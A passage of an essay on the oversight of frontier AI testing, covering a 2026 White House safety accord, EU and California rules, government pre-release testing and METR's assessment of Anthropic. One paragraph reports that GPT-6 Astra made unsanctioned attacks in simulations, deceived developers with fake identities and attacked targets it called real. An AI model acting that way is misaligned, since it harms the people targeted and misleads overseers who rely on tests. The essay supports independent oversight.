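One response is to use insiders and outsiders together. On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control set out in the accord.

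In the **controls** layer, the company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. This includes looking for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and making sure the model doesn't break into other people's systems. Heron's red team could belong here, since attacking a model is one way to learn what it can do.

A second group, the **internal checking team**, checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. If engineers had added a filter to stop Heron from obeying hidden instructions, this team would check that the filter worked and that nobody had closed the ticket before the problem was fixed. A red team could also do this job, but it shouldn't check controls that it runs itself.

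**An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls are working.

An independent board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from internal and external reviewers, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The committee could help internal testers most, because they would no longer depend on the launch executive to pass on their reports. This would be a real change at Meta and SpaceX, whose published policies did not specify where in the organization their testers work. OpenAI already had such a committee.

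The accord set no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
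| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are in an awkward order, because an auditor who starts in December may have no standards to audit against for a month. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so the directors could review the company's compliance in January before any auditor has reported. The directors may not meet by then, since the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for it.

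The accord gives none of the four layers the power to block a release. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but a repair after the launch would seem to satisfy that. If Heron's developer had signed the accord, its internal team, auditor and directors could all have known about the email leak on 15 April, and the company could still have launched with the flaw on 20 April. A board can stop a launch anyway, but the accord doesn't require it to decide beforehand whether to do so.

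The accord also has no penalties for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Its signatories disagree on how much it settles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start, and Mascellino notes that the text allows the measures to become law later.

The December dates set when an internal team must exist, but not how independent it must be. A company could put the team under its head of research and still meet the deadline. The company will also choose and hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

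### What Europe and California require

Some companies also have legal duties. In January 2026 METR published a reference for AI companies' staff that covered California's SB 53, the European Union's code of practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The European and Californian rules differ considerably on internal testers.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, and to reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

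SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal roles | Separates owning a risk, monitoring it, checking the process and overseeing it from the board | The company describes its own governance |
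| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | The company discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks | Protection for employees who work on the gravest risks, and an anonymous internal channel |
| Release | Only if the company judges the risk acceptable | The company publishes a report on the model by the time it releases it |

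Under the structure the code treats as adequate, the executive who monitors the company's risks must not also be responsible for research or product development. An executive in charge of both research and safety, as OpenAI reportedly planned to have in July 2026, could not fill that role, although the company could give it to someone else. Under the code, companies should also give staff who assess risks enough independence and the right incentives to be unbiased, along with enough money, people and computing power.

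The code's exceptions to its outside evaluation requirement are fairly generous. A company can skip the evaluation if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could apply often, because the field has few qualified evaluators.

SB 53 gives testers a way around the company's structure without changing it. Suppose a Heron tester has good reason to think that the model could help someone kill more than 50 people, and her manager won't listen. She can go to California's attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. She can also report the danger anonymously inside the company, which must update her every month on its response and share such reports with its officers and directors every quarter. For a model that takes seven weeks to get from training to launch, a quarterly report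 could easily arrive too late. The protection covers employees but not outside contractors. Heron's email leak is not dangerous enough to qualify on its own, so reporting it would be protected only if the company had also broken SB 53.

Neither set of rules gives a red team a veto. Both let the company decide first whether to release a model, but the European Commission can overrule it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model or order its withdrawal. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much to a company with revenue in the billions. The Commission's power comes closest to what Jackson wants, though a company can launch a model without the Commission's approval.

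### Government testing before release

The American government can also test some models before they go on sale, if their developers let it. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to give it access to a model for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The administration had considered 90 days, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has the final say on which models qualify.

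Government testers don't depend on the company for their pay or promotion, so in that respect they are more independent than any in-house team. But the order gives them no power to hold a model back, and it expressly rules out using its provisions to create a licence or permit for new models. Lewis Brisbois thinks taking part may become close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could attract suspicion and damage its reputation. A company that took part and then ignored what the tests found might face similar pressure, but only if someone revealed the results, and the benchmarks are classified.

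The order also concentrates on hacking, so government testers who followed it closely might find that Heron could break into a power company but never test it on nerve agents.

A government tester can publish findings that a company would have little reason to advertise. According to Jackson, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had made more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. In some of these attacks, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real. OpenAI had published unflattering results of its own about the model, so it wasn't hiding everything. But the institute published its findings more than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

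### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An external evaluator's independence depends on who chooses and pays it, what it can see, and who controls what it publishes. METR's work at Anthropic between August and October 2026 is a good test case because both organisations have described the terms in some detail. METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI was speeding up their development. It did not decide whether a particular model should go on sale.

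Anthropic chose the evaluator itself, inviting METR to do the work, and during the assessment Amodei publicly recommended METR for this kind of role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the company's criteria. Evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial part of that test well. Donations pay for most of its work, and it refuses money from AI companies and their employees. But it accepts large amounts of free computing credit from the companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that took offence could withdraw the credit or not invite METR back. METR acknowledged in its report that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving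 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR had much more time than most testers get. Its staff worked on the assessment for just over 11 weeks, but Bot Mutiny puts their combined effort at only about two and a half full-time people, or some 28 weeks of work for one person. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied figures on computing power and staffing, as well as test scores, including those of unreleased models.

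Anthropic could still limit what METR examined by refusing individual requests, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, though METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but the result would have helped outsiders understand the company's priorities.

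METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

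METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Readers can check the part of the reasoning based on a set of public and internal benchmarks. Scores on these had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, although other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The report leaves out most of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about two. Readers learn a lot from the report if they already trust METR, but it gives them little evidence for judging whether METR is too friendly or too hostile to Anthropic.

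Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who is now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted, according to Brinsa, that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. This is a better excuse than commercial secrecy usually is, because publishing methods for faster AI research would worsen the danger that METR was studying. But outsiders cannot check it, and a company could use it just as easily to hide embarrassing evidence.

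### Was METR independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

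One case from the assessment supports the worry about personal ties. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and received an offer, but turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR handled it about as well as it could have, but AI companies want to hire people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them.

METR's published findings are the best evidence on the other side. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In its private report, the company was less sure and considered a factor above two plausible. METR read both, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),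 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that was simply doing Anthropic a favour would not have published this in the month when the company planned to list its shares.

Gyges' point about authority still holds, because METR could contradict Anthropic in public but couldn't make the company slow down, correct its report or hold back a model.

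The terms for outside reviewers have at least improved. When METR staff studied GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, they had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and METR later insisted that the work not be called an audit. Anthropic could still have vetoed publication of the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which predated the new arrangement, but it allowed publication and made no redactions. In November, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it had done so.

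The obvious next step is to show the missing evidence to someone outside Anthropic who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would rather have a redacted report than none, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A second evaluator could study the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed with the first. Companies that follow the EU's code already give the European regulator a fuller report on each model than they publish.

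An external evaluator could also make the internal red team stronger. Suppose the head of Heron's red team sent her findings to the launch executive and an outside evaluator at the same time. The evaluator wouldn't have to rediscover the nerve agent problem in a few weeks of testing, and the company couldn't hide it by cutting her team. If the evaluator also had to send a regulator an unredacted copy before the launch, a chief executive who shipped anyway would know that someone with the power to withdraw the model had read the same report.
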